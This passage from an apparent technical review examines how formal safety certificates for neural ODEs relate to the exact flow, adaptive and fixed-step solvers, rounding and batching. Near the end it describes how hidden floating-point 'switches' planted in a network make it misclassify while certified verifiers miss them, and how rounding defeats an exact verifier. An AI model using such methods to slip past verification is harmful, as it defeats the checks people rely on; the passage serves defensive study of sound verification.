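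Zeqiri and colleagues do not report how often their solver and the exact flow give different labels. If they rarely do, certifying the solver has little practical advantage over certifying the flow for typical images. However, a proof for every input in a set must also cover the rare inputs where the labels differ.

### What the certificate does not cover

A GAINS certificate holds only for the controlled solver and the settings used in the proof, including α, the tolerance, the minimum step size and the stored first step. If a company certifies a model this way and then runs it with a library's ordinary Dormand–Prince solver, the proof no longer applies, even if the two solvers have similar average accuracy.

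The certificate also says nothing about the exact flow, because GAINS does not compute a bound on the error at time T.

Existing models are harder to certify. Replacing the solver in a trained model is easy, but in the main experiments GAINS certified none of the models trained by standard or adversarial methods. In practice, the developer has to train the model for certification from the start and accept some loss of accuracy.

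### Freezing the step sequence

A developer could also run an adaptive solver on a typical input, record its accepted steps, and use the same steps for every input. The steps may have different sizes, but they no longer depend on the input, so the solver unrolls into a single network. If the vector field is Lipschitz, the network's output is also continuous in the input.

Freezing the steps removes error control. In the jump example, where the tolerance is 0.1, a solver with a frozen step of 0.5 would use it even for the input 2, where the estimated error is 0.25. Recording steps from the most difficult inputs in a dataset would help, but a new input might need shorter ones. The program could still compute the error estimate at each frozen step and reject any input whose estimate exceeds the tolerance. The certificate would then cover every answer the program gives, but some inputs would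 get no answer.

The deployed program must use the same frozen sequence as the proof. Freezing the steps separately around each test image, while deploying the adaptive solver, would prove something about a different function for each image. Such a proof applies to the deployed solver only if the verifier also shows that every input in the set leads to the same step choices. In GAINS, this happens when the graph never branches, which the step attack shows is rare for models with standard training.

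### Switching to a fixed-step solver

The simplest alternative is to deploy a fixed-step solver, which existing verifiers can handle without a trajectory graph. Ott and colleagues found that models trained with loose tolerances can depend on their solver, so the developer may have to retrain an existing model with the fixed-step solver.

A fixed step also has to be short enough for the most difficult input, so easy inputs take more steps than they need, and the unrolled network is deeper. A fixed-step solver with 100 steps could therefore be harder to certify than an adaptive solver that takes only five or ten, even though the adaptive solver's graph has several branches.

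For a new model, a fixed-step solver is usually the simpler choice if it reaches the required accuracy in a modest number of steps. GAINS makes more sense when inputs differ greatly in difficulty, or when the forecast time varies, as in PhysioNet.

### Work since GAINS

As of December 2026, no successor that certifies an adaptive solver appears to have been published. Recent tools for neural ODEs mostly certify the exact flow. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) proposes a fast way to enclose the flow in boxes, and TNODEV uses this method by default.

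The method builds an equation with twice as many variables, whose solution gives the lower and upper ends of the box. In TNODEV, Sayed and colleagues compute that solution with a numerical solver. This solver calculates the bounds, but the model being certified is still the exact flow. A fully rigorous proof would also need to add a margin to the bounds for the solver's error.

The paper on TNODEV compares ten tools and techniques for neural ODEs, none of which covers the input-dependent steps of a deployed solver. The comparison omits GAINS itself, so it can't rule out a successor to GAINS.

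The NNV toolbox has supported neural ODEs since version 2.0, but *NNV3* (2026) concentrates on other architectures and applications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists NNV3's additions as graph neural networks, video, fairness and changes to a network's weights. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026) addresses numerical solver error, but it certifies the gradients used in training, not the trained model's outputs.

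## When does a proof about one object carry over to the other?

A safety proof for the flow or the solver carries over to the other if its safety margin is larger than the largest possible difference between the two. This requires a proven bound on the difference that holds for every input in the set. The standard bound is often too large to be useful, but a tighter one is available when the vector field doesn't make errors grow.

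### The transfer rule

Suppose φ(x) and Ψ(x) differ by at most ε for every input x in X. If a verifier has enclosed the solver's outputs in a set, every output of the flow lies within ε of that set. The verifier can enlarge the set by ε in all directions and check whether the enlarged set still lies in the safe set S. If it does, the flow is safe too. The same method can be used to extend a proof about the flow to the solver.

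For example, take dx/dt = x with inputs from 0 to 1 and T = 1. Five Euler steps give outputs of up to 2.488, and the classical bound derived below puts the flow within 0.467 of the solver. The flow's outputs therefore can't exceed 2.955, so an upper limit of 3 holds for both. The solver's outputs also stay below 2.5, but only by 0.012, which is too little for the rule to apply, and the flow exceeds that limit.

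A counterexample transfers if it misses the safe set by more than the error bound ε. If the limit is 2, the solver's output for the input 1 exceeds it by 0.488. This is more than ε = 0.467, so the flow's output for that input is also unsafe. The error bound has to hold only for that input, so it can be tighter than a bound for the whole input set. TNODEV would need such a bound to be sure that its numerically computed counterexamples apply to the flow. An inconclusive result doesn't transfer.

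For a classifier, the allowed difference between the final states of the flow and the solver depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, show that a change in the input can't alter the label if it is smaller than the margin divided by twice the classifier's Lipschitz constant. The same result applies to the layer that turns x(T) into scores, so if the margin is 0.6 and the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2, the flow and the solver give the same label whenever their final states differ by less than 0.15. For a set of inputs, the verifier has to use a lower bound on the margin that it can prove for the whole set.

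### The classical bound for Euler's method

Each Euler step adds to the error in two ways. It ignores the bend in the true solution, which by Taylor's theorem costs at most h²M/2, where M bounds the solution's second derivative. It also evaluates f at the computed state instead of the true one. If the error so far is e_k, this changes the value of f by at most L e_k. The error after the step therefore satisfies

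e_(k+1) ≤ (1 + hL) e_k + h²M/2.

The error starts at zero, and each new contribution of h²M/2 grows by a factor of at most 1 + hL in every later step. Adding up the contributions of K steps gives

error at time T ≤ (hM/2) · ((1 + hL)^K − 1)/L ≤ (hM/2) · (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

The second inequality holds because 1 + hL is at most e^(hL). Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, prove the bound this way for residual networks, with T = 1.

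For dx/dt = −4 tanh(x), L is 4 and M is about 6.16. With T = 1, the factor (e^(LT) − 1)/L is about 13.4, so the bound is about 41.3h. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, Euler's method needs 413 steps.

The actual error is much smaller than the bound. With only 31 steps, Euler's method takes the input 1.5 to 0.0313, and the flow takes it to 0.0390, a difference of less than 0.008. The bound is loose mainly because its derivation uses the fastest error growth that L allows. Here the slope of f at zero is −4, which pulls solutions together, but L depends only on the size of the slope, not its sign.

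### Fields that do not push solutions apart

The function −4 tanh(x) decreases as x increases, so the gap between two solutions never grows. Euler's method shares this property if its steps are short enough. One step maps x to x − 4h tanh(x), and the slope of this map lies between 1 − 4h and 1. If h is at most 1/2, the slope is never below −1, so a step can't widen the gap between two states. (Above 1/2, the false cycle appears.) Old errors then no longer grow, and each step adds at most h²M/2, which gives

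error at time T ≤ hMT/2.

With this bound, 31 steps are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

A one-sided Lipschitz constant captures this behaviour for vector fields in general. It is a number m such that

(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ m |x − y|²

for all states x and y, where the dot is the inner product. The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance between two solutions changes. Two solutions that start a distance d apart are therefore at most d·e^(mT) apart at time T. The best m is never larger than L, and it can be zero or negative. For a field with one state variable it is the largest slope of f, as Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, note.

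For −4 tanh(x), m is 0 over all states. Between −1.5 and 1.5 the slope is never above −0.72, so m is −0.72 there and old errors shrink. The table shows how many Euler steps each constant requires to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

| Constant used in the bound | Steps for T = 1 | Steps for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 413 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| m = 0 | 31 | 3,080 |
| m = −0.72, for states between −1.5 and 1.5 | 23 | 426 |

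When m is negative, the error bound stops growing with T, because earlier errors decay as new ones arise. Over long time spans, whether a proof is possible can depend on the choice of constant.

### Finding a one-sided constant for a network

With several state variables, one can compute m from the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. For ordinary distances, m is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 over all states. Mathematicians call this eigenvalue the logarithmic norm of J. According to *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, Germund Dahlquist introduced it in a 1958 thesis to derive error bounds for differential equations. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) notes that a bound based on the logarithmic norm can decay with time, while one based on the ordinary matrix norm always grows.

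For a one-layer field σ(Ax + b), where σ is the activation function, the Jacobian J is the weight matrix A with each row multiplied by a slope of σ. The slopes depend on the state, so *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) takes the worst case over all combinations of slopes that σ allows. The resulting constant is valid, but some of these combinations may not occur at any state.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) reports that standard gradient training does not generally keep m moderate, and proposes adjusting the weights to reduce it. When m is large and positive, the one-sided bound is little better than the classical one.

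A constant of zero also doesn't guarantee that Euler's method keeps errors from growing. The field dx/dt = −πa, da/dt = πx rotates the plane, so solutions stay the same distance apart and m is 0. But each Euler step multiplies distances by √(1 + π²h²), which is more than 1 for every h. Davydov and Bullo explain that if m is negative, Euler's method also brings states together when the step size is suitable. If f is minus the gradient of a convex function, as −4 tanh(x) is, Euler steps with any h up to 2/L don't push states apart.

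One can also use m without studying the solver's steps, by advancing both the true and the computed state with the exact flow instead of an Euler step. The old error then grows by a factor of at most e^(mh), and each step adds the local error of an Euler step from the computed state. For the rotation, this gives a bound of hMT/2 at any step size. However, M must then cover the true solutions that start from the solver's states, and these solutions may lie outside the flow's own reachable set.

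The second derivative doesn't exist everywhere if f is a ReLU network. *Smoother Flow Matching via Contrastive Trajectory Repulsion* (2026), which concerns generative models with a learned velocity field, gives a one-step error bound that avoids it:

½ (LV + B) h².

Here V is the highest speed near the trajectory, and B bounds how quickly the field changes with time. If f doesn't depend on time, B is zero and LV takes the place of M. In the tanh example, LV is 14.5, while M is 6.16, so the number of steps for T = 1 rises from 31 to 73. This bound is looser but requires only a Lipschitz field.

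### An error set instead of a number

A single number ε treats all directions alike, but the solver's error may always fall on the same side or be much larger in one coordinate than another. In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) instead compute a set of possible errors. They compare the flow at T = 1 with a one-block residual network, u + f(u), which is one Euler step of size 1 from the input u.

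By Taylor's theorem, the difference between the two depends on the second derivative of the solution. The chain rule gives x″ = f′(x) f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian. The method first encloses the reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to 1. It then encloses all the values of

½ f′(x) f(x)

for states x in the tube. This is the error set, and the flow's output is the network's output plus an error from the set.

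Sayed and colleagues give one algorithm for each direction of transfer. To certify the flow, the verifier encloses the residual network's outputs, adds the error set (every point of one set is added to every point of the other), and checks whether the result lies in S. To certify the residual network, it encloses the flow's outputs, adds the error set with its sign reversed, and makes the same check. If the result doesn't fit in S, either algorithm returns "unknown".

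They tested both algorithms on a fixed-point attractor with five state variables and the field f(x) = −10⁻⁶x + W tanh(x), where W is a matrix. The input set was a box with side lengths between about 0.05 and 0.16. The safe set restricted only the first two output coordinates, the first to 0.2–0.6 and the second to 0.3–0.85.

The reachability toolbox CORA enclosed the tube in 20 zonotopes, one for each part of the time interval, and then computed an error zonotope for each. The final error set was the smallest box around all 20 error zonotopes, and its largest error in any coordinate was 0.064. Both algorithms proved safety. Some simulated outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the enclosure of the residual network's outputs, so the enlargement was necessary.

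For comparison, Sayed and colleagues adapted the bound of Sander and colleagues to the same example. With L = 3.62, the factor (e^L − 1)/L is about 10, which raises 0.064 to 0.64. A box with this error in every dimension has about 16 million times the volume of the error set, and it was too large to carry a safety proof over in either direction.

The tenfold difference makes the older result look weaker than it is. The recursion behind that result starts with zero error, so after one step of size 1 the error is at most M/2, which is 0.064 here. The extra factor of 10 appears only when one replaces 1 + L with e^L, which simplifies the formula but is unnecessary for a single Euler step. The newer method's real advantage is that its error set can be narrow in some directions and off-centre.

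### A gap in the error formula

Sayed and colleagues use a form of Taylor's theorem in which the error equals half the second derivative at one unknown time t*. This form holds for a single state variable but can fail for several.

Suppose a point starts at (1, 0) and moves counterclockwise around the unit circle at constant speed, making one full turn by t = 1. The flow brings it back to (1, 0), while an Euler step of size 1 follows the initial velocity to (1, 2π). The error has length 2π, or about 6.3. Half the second derivative has length 2π², or about 19.7, throughout the motion, so evaluating it at a single time can't give the correct error.

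The formula does hold for each coordinate separately, though the time may differ between coordinates. A box limits each coordinate independently, so any box that contains half the second derivative at every time in the step also contains the error. The same is true of any convex set, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, because the error is half a weighted average of the second derivatives during the step.

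The union of the 20 error zonotopes may not be convex, so the paper's claim that it contains every error is not justified in general. In the circle example, a union of small sets covering the values of half the second derivative would form a thin ring of radius 19.7, and the true error would lie in the hole. The experiment uses a box as its final error set, which avoids this problem, so the safety results are sound.

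### Limits of the method

A single Euler step of size 1 is too coarse for many neural ODEs. For dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) with inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 and T = 1, the error set would reach 3.08, more than the largest input.

The method also requires a smooth vector field. Sayed and colleagues note that bounded derivatives would be enough in theory, so the method could cover ReLU networks by treating the active and inactive cases separately. They leave this and time-dependent fields for future work.

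When f depends on time, the second derivative of the solution includes an extra term, the rate at which f changes with time. This term can be large when a residual network has different weights in each block. Sander and colleagues give an example with N blocks whose weights alternate between 1 and −1, where each block adds the square of its weight divided by N. The network adds 1 in total. A differential equation whose weight moves smoothly between the same two values adds only 1/3, because the weight passes through zero between blocks. The difference is 2/3 for any number of blocks.

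Both algorithms also need the neural ODE's reachable tube. In an AIhub interview, *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), Sayed says the idea of letting a proof about an ordinary network cover the neural ODE came mainly from the lack of verification tools for neural ODEs. But computing the error set already requires a tool that encloses the neural ODE's solutions. The last part of the tube encloses the neural ODE's outputs, so the user could check directly whether that part lies in S.

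The algorithm for certifying the flow can still help when the tube is crude. In the earlier example, a validated step for dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) produced a tight result from the rough interval between 0 and 1.5. Rescaling time so that the step has size 1 leaves the algorithm's calculation unchanged.

A tube is unnecessary if one can bound the second derivative for all states, but the bound may be very loose. In the five-dimensional example, each coordinate of f and each row of its Jacobian contributes at most about 3.62, which gives an error bound of about 6.6. Using the tube reduces the error bound to 0.064.

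### Extending the error set to many steps

For K Euler steps, a verifier can update the error set after every step. Let e_k now be the flow's state minus the solver's state after k steps. Subtracting the solver's step from the flow's gives

e_(k+1) = (I + hJ) e_k + r_k,

where I is the identity matrix, J is an average of the Jacobian between the two states, and r_k is the local error. The verifier encloses r_k by bounding (h²/2) f′(x) f(x) in a box over the part of the tube that belongs to that step. It must also bound J over a region that contains the states of both the flow and the solver, as well as the straight segments between them.

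In the tanh example with 23 steps and T = 1, each r_k lies between 0 and 0.0059. The factor 1 + hJ lies between 0.82 and 0.97, so the final error is between 0 and 0.097. Because the error is never negative, the solver's output is never above the flow's. Any upper limit that holds for the flow therefore also holds for this solver with no extra margin, which a bound on only the size of the error would not be enough to show.

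With several variables, repeatedly enclosing the errors in boxes can cause the same wrapping effect as in flow verification, and the same remedies apply.

For a higher-order method, r_k is the method's local error, which is usually much smaller but involves higher derivatives of f. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* notes that Runge–Kutta methods can give tighter bounds than Euler's method. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2016) use Runge–Kutta methods to compute guaranteed bounds on the exact solution for a whole interval of starting states. They bound the method's error to enclose the flow, but the same kind of bound is needed to transfer a proof to the solver.

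### The defect of an adaptive solver

These calculations require a known sequence of steps, which an adaptive solver doesn't have. Its tolerance can't replace an error bound. *Runge-Kutta Methods* (2011) finds that when a solver continues from its higher-order result, controlling the local error can also keep the global error within the tolerance for a while, but the global error eventually exceeds it.

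The defect method sets aside how the solver chose its steps and examines the finished result. It joins the computed states into a continuous curve p(t) that starts at the input and ends at the solver's output. The defect is the amount by which this curve fails to satisfy the equation:

δ(t) = p′(t) − f(p(t)).

The curve is then an exact solution of dx/dt = f(x) + δ(t). Unlike a modified equation, this equation exists for every run of every solver, because δ can depend on time.

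The gap between p and the true solution grows at a rate of at most m times its current size, plus the size of the defect. If the defect never exceeds D, then

error at time T ≤ D · (e^(mT) − 1)/m,

or D·T if m is zero. Enright and Higham (1991), in *Parallel Defect Control*, point out that such a bound doesn't depend on the numerical method. Davydov and Bullo give the corresponding inequality for systems with a negative m, treating the added term as an outside disturbance.

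For example, the adaptive solver with a jump solves dx/dt = −x up to T = 0.5, using Heun steps that it halves when the estimated error is above 0.1. For a step that starts at a positive state y, a suitable curve is y(1 − s + s²/2), where s is the time since the step began. This curve ends exactly at Heun's result, and its defect is ys²/2. The largest defect in a step of size h is therefore h²y/2, which is also the solver's error estimate, so every accepted step has a defect of at most 0.1, whatever its size.

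Since m is −1, the solver's output is always within 0.0394 of the flow's. For inputs from 0.7 to 0.802, the flow's largest output is 0.4865, so the solver's outputs can't exceed 0.526. A proof that the flow stays below 0.53 therefore carries over to the solver, even though the solver map jumps at 0.8.

The error bound depends on the choice of curve. A straight line from 0.8 to 0.5 would have a defect of up to 0.2, which doubles the bound. Straight lines also lose the accuracy of high-order methods, because their defect shrinks only in proportion to h. Enright and Higham recommend curves that match both the computed states and the values of f at the ends of each step.

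### Sampled and guaranteed defects

The link between the defect and the error estimate in this example is a coincidence. In the earlier example with f(x) = min(1, 4|x − 0.5|), the Euler–Heun solver jumps from 0 to 1 in one step with an estimated error of zero. The line p(t) = t has a defect of 0 at both ends of the step but 1 in the middle. A bound on the defect over the whole step would reveal the problem, but a sample at t = 0.2 would give 0.

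Existing solvers that control the defect usually sample it. According to Enright and Higham, an earlier method by Enright checks one point per step and typically underestimates the maximum defect by a factor of less than 10. Their method takes several shorter steps in parallel to build a curve whose defect has a predictable shape, so the solver can sample near the maximum. The prediction becomes exact only as the step size goes to zero, so it is not a guarantee for a particular run.

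Corless and Corliss, in *Rationale for Guaranteed ODE Defect Control*, replace the sample with a proven bound. At each step, their solver computes a continuous approximate solution and uses interval arithmetic to enclose its defect over the entire step. If the bound is above the limit, the solver shortens the step and tries again. If it is far below the limit, the solver lengthens the step. Otherwise, the solver accepts the step.

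Their example is dx/dt = x − x² with x(0) = 1/2 and the approximate solution 1/2 + t/4 − t³/96, in which they deliberately made the last coefficient wrong. The defect is

t²/32 − t⁴/192 + t⁶/9216.

With a limit of 0.001, this curve would be acceptable for steps up to about 0.179. The calculation doesn't require the true solution, and the error in the coefficient only makes the defect larger.

Corless and Corliss argue that a small defect is often enough, even without a guarantee of an accurate solution to the original equation, because a physical model already leaves out small influences and the defect may be no larger than these. Multiplying the defect by a condition number gives a bound on the global error, but they describe this number as hard to compute exactly and sometimes overly pessimistic. If m is known, (e^(mT) − 1)/m is a proven upper bound on the condition number.

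Recent verification tools can also bound defects of neural networks. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) train networks to approximate the solution of a known equation, whereas in a neural ODE the network is the vector field. They prove a bound on the defect over the whole domain and multiply it by a constant that depends on the equation. They also construct functions that have no defect at any sampled point but are wrong almost everywhere else, so even a very large sample cannot replace a proof.

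For the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, dReal certified the defect from time 0 to 1. The table compares the resulting error bounds with the difference from a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solution, for three values of a parameter that makes the equation harder to solve.

| Parameter | Difference from the numerical solution | Certified bounds for the two variables |
|---|---|---|
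| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.017 and 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.024 and 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.041 and 0.232 |

The bounds are about 30 to 400 times larger than the observed differences. They also apply to only one starting state, whereas a safety certificate has to cover a set of them.

### Bounding the defect for every input

To cover a whole input set, the proof needs a bound D on the defect that holds throughout every run from an input in the set. It also needs a value of m that holds everywhere the flow and the interpolated curves can go, and on the straight segments between them.

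One way to get D is to deploy a solver that accepts a step only after proving that the step's defect is at most D, as in the algorithm of Corless and Corliss. Every completed run then satisfies the error bound, so nobody has to list the possible step sequences in advance. The solver must return no answer if it can't reach D with the smallest step it allows. It also has to bound the neural network over a small region at every step, which makes each prediction slower.

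Another way is to compute the bound before deployment, using a trajectory graph like the one in GAINS. For each node, the verifier would bound the defect over all states in the node's box and all times in the step. The largest bound in the graph is then a valid D. GAINS doesn't do this calculation, but its graph covers every step that the controlled solver can take. If the solver can fall back to constant steps without error checks, the graph must include the defects of those steps too.

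A verifier can also avoid the separate error bound by proving safety for

dx/dt = f(x) + d(t)

with every disturbance d(t) of size at most D. The flow is the case in which the disturbance is always zero, and each interpolated solver run is a case in which the disturbance equals that run's defect. One proof therefore covers both the flow and the solver. Abate and colleagues use a disturbance in the same way in their neural abstractions. The proof still requires a guaranteed D, but the reachability tool can follow the disturbance's effect through the actual vector field instead of relying on one worst-case constant m.

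## Does a certificate for the solver cover the program that runs?

A certificate for the solver does not automatically cover the program that runs. The solver map Ψ uses exact real numbers, while a program rounds almost every result to a number it can store. The rounding error is usually far smaller than the discretization error when the steps are fixed, but with adaptive steps, one rounding error can change which steps the program takes. Some libraries also choose the steps for a whole batch of inputs together, so the output for one input can depend on the others.

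### Rounding in a fixed-step solver

Near 1, neighbouring single-precision (32-bit) numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, and double-precision (64-bit) numbers about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rounding to the nearest number adds an error of at most half that gap per operation, and the equation then stretches or shrinks this error as it would any other.

For dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) with inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, T = 1 and 31 Euler steps, no step widens the gap between two states. So if rounding adds an error of at most 10⁻⁷ per step, it adds at most 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ in total. The bound on the discretization error is 0.1. Shorter steps reduce the discretization error but require more roundings. As the number of steps increases, the sum of the two bounds falls to a minimum of about 0.001 at about 5,500 steps, then rises.

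A tiny rounding error matters if the proof has no margin. Suppose dx/dt = 1, inputs range from −1 to 0, and outputs are safe if they are at most 1. In exact arithmetic, ten Euler steps of 0.1 take the largest input, 0, to exactly 1, so the solver is safe. Adding 0.1 ten times gives about 1.00000012 in single precision, which is unsafe, and 0.9999999999999999 in double precision, which is safe. A certificate with a margin of 0.001 would have covered both programs.

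### A rounding error that changes the steps

The earlier adaptive solver for dx/dt = −x up to T = 0.5 accepts a step of 0.5 if the estimated error, 0.125x, is at most 0.1. Otherwise, it halves the step. For inputs from 0.80000001 to 0.802, the solver in exact arithmetic takes two steps and its outputs stay below 0.49.

One of these inputs is 0.8000000119, the single-precision number nearest to 0.8. Its estimated error is 0.00000000149 above the limit of 0.1, so the exact solver rejects the step and outputs 0.4883. But a single-precision program can't store 0.1 exactly, and the number it stores is also 0.00000000149 too large. The estimate therefore equals the stored limit, and the program accepts the step and outputs 0.5. If outputs are safe only up to 0.49, a correct proof that the exact solver's output is safe doesn't hold for the program.

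The output changes by 0.012, about eight million times the rounding error in the limit. Double precision reduces the range of affected inputs but not the size of the jump, which depends mainly on the tolerance.

A verifier that follows several step sequences, as GAINS does, could account for rounding. It would widen its bounds on the estimated error by the largest possible rounding error before deciding whether to branch.

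Rounding matters more when tolerances are very strict. Diffrax recommends double precision for its stricter pair of tolerances, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. For a component of size 1, this pair gives an error limit smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so rounding noise can determine whether the solver accepts a step. The solver also has to store the time, which *torchdiffeq* keeps in double precision by default. Its documentation (Chen, 2021) warns that single precision is faster but makes underflow errors more likely.

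### Verified networks that fail in practice

Experiments on ordinary networks show that rounding can invalidate real certificates. An unrolled fixed-step solver is an ordinary network, so rounding can invalidate its certificates too.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained image classifiers to resist attacks and chose 32 certified images from each of two datasets. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel to try to make the program change its label.

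They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each dataset had an allowed change that altered the label despite the certificate.

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit multiplication | 3 | 6 |
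| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable. Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary images.

Looser bounds often give a verifier some margin by accident. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still got wrong certificates from it by designing the network themselves.

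Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how a malicious designer can exploit the difference between theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, and practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. The two differ partly because the order of additions affects rounding. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

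They built neurons from sums like this one and used them as hidden switches in an MNIST classifier. When a switch detects a particular precision or order of addition, the network gives wrong labels. A network designed to fail in single precision had an accuracy of 0.11% there and 98.11% in double precision. Another network, designed to detect changes in the order of addition, gave these results:

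| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Changing the batch size alone turned the bad behaviour on or off, because libraries may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration detected the switch in the table, but none detected the precision switch or the hardest order switch. That order switch didn't activate in any deployment setting they tried, although some valid orders of addition would activate it.

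The same attack works on a neural ODE. If N is a network with a hidden switch, one Euler step of size 1 for the earlier equations dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = N(x) returns exactly what the program for N returns, including its wrong labels. The attack matters most when a developer certifies a model from an untrusted source. The outputs of a network without a planted switch would normally differ much less between machines.

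### Can a proof cover the rounding?

According to Szász and colleagues, interval arithmetic is practically sound if the program always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, checking one order isn't enough. They suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard.

A verifier doesn't need the exact worst case, however, because a classical bound on the rounding error holds for every order of addition. When a program adds n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 512 numbers whose absolute values sum to 10, this is about 0.0003. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 4, which is large enough for a verifier to detect the switch. A verifier could add this margin at every neuron, though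 the margins would accumulate over many solver steps.

The bound doesn't cover Winograd convolution, which calculates different intermediate products. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results cover. They also suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed units. If the exact result is always a multiple of some unit and the rounding error is less than half that unit, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

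### Rounding inside the verification tools

A verifier makes its own rounding errors. A carefully written one rounds outwards, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up, so the computed interval always contains the exact one. This keeps the verifier's errors from invalidating the proof about the exact flow or solver, but it doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program.

Reachability tools differ in whether they account for rounding errors. According to its 2016 manual, CORA's interval arithmetic ignores them. NNVODE uses CORA for nonlinear equations, so its enclosures for those equations also omit rounding errors, unless the version of CORA it uses accounts for them. In double precision, these errors are usually tiny compared with the enclosure, but the result is not fully rigorous without them.

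JuliaReach describes one of its methods as numerically sound because it uses rigorous interval bounds in its Taylor approximation. Its package *ReachabilityAnalysis* uses TaylorModels.jl, which, according to JuliaIntervals, computes solutions with guaranteed error bounds. These descriptions don't show that every algorithm in JuliaReach rounds outwards. Careful rounding also doesn't prevent programming errors, such as the soundness bugs in Flow* and JuliaReach mentioned earlier.

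### Do inputs in a batch share their steps?

Programs often process many inputs at once. Chen and colleagues proposed doing this by joining the states into one large differential equation. Each input's equation and exact flow stay the same, but an adaptive solver then accepts or rejects each step for the whole batch together.

torchdiffeq works this way. By default, Chen explains, the library decides whether to accept a step using one root-mean-square error over the entire input tensor. One input can therefore exceed the limit if the others have small errors, just as one component of a state can. In a batch of 256 inputs with one state variable each, a single input's error can be up to 16 times the limit.

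In the example with dx/dt = −x, a shared error estimate has these effects:

| Input | Other input in the batch | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.802 | none | two | 0.4895 |
| 0.802 | 0 | one | 0.5013 |
| 0.7 | none | one | 0.4375 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | two | 0.4272 |

If outputs are safe up to 0.49, the input 0.802 gives a safe output when run alone but an unsafe one when it shares a batch with the input 0. The input 0 is easy to solve and lowers the batch's average error, so the solver accepts a step that it would otherwise reject.

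*Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (Berry, Handley and colleagues, 2026) describes torchdiffeq's shared step as the one that the most demanding input requires. This is only approximately true by default, as the table shows, because torchdiffeq averages the error over the batch. Users can supply a different error measure, such as the largest error of any single input. That would prevent easy inputs from hiding a difficult input's error, but the steps would still depend on the whole batch.

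In the *torchode* paper, Lienen and Günnemann (2022) measured how many extra steps solvers take when the inputs in a batch share step sizes. On a batch of Van der Pol oscillators, which need very different step sizes at different times, torchdiffeq and torchdyn took up to four times as many steps as solvers that treat each input separately. The effect was small for two learned models. On one, a network that predicts physical measurements, torchode took 13.2 steps on average and torchdiffeq took 13.6, with nearly identical prediction errors. They suspect that someone could design a batch to maximize the error for one chosen input, but they didn't test this.

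torchode keeps a separate step size and error estimate for each input. According to its *Comparison to other solvers*, an input therefore always takes the same number of steps, whatever else is in the batch. Berry and colleagues note that Diffrax also steps each input independently when the user batches with JAX's vmap function. Even with these libraries, a different batch size could change the order of additions inside the vector field, and the resulting rounding difference could flip a decision near a threshold.

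If the deployed solver uses the same steps for every input in a batch, a certificate for a single input set needs an extra assumption. The simplest is that the program runs one input at a time. Otherwise, the proof must cover every possible combination of inputs in a batch. For GAINS's image classifiers, which have 512 state variables, a batch of 256 would mean verifying a system with 131,072 variables. A fixed-step solver avoids the problem because its steps don't depend on the batch.

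### Proofs that reach the code

A proof can cover everything from the true solution to the program's source code. In *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Kellison and Appel (2022) gave such a proof for a harmonic oscillator, whose position q and momentum p satisfy dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. They used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step by computer.

Their C program uses the leapfrog method:

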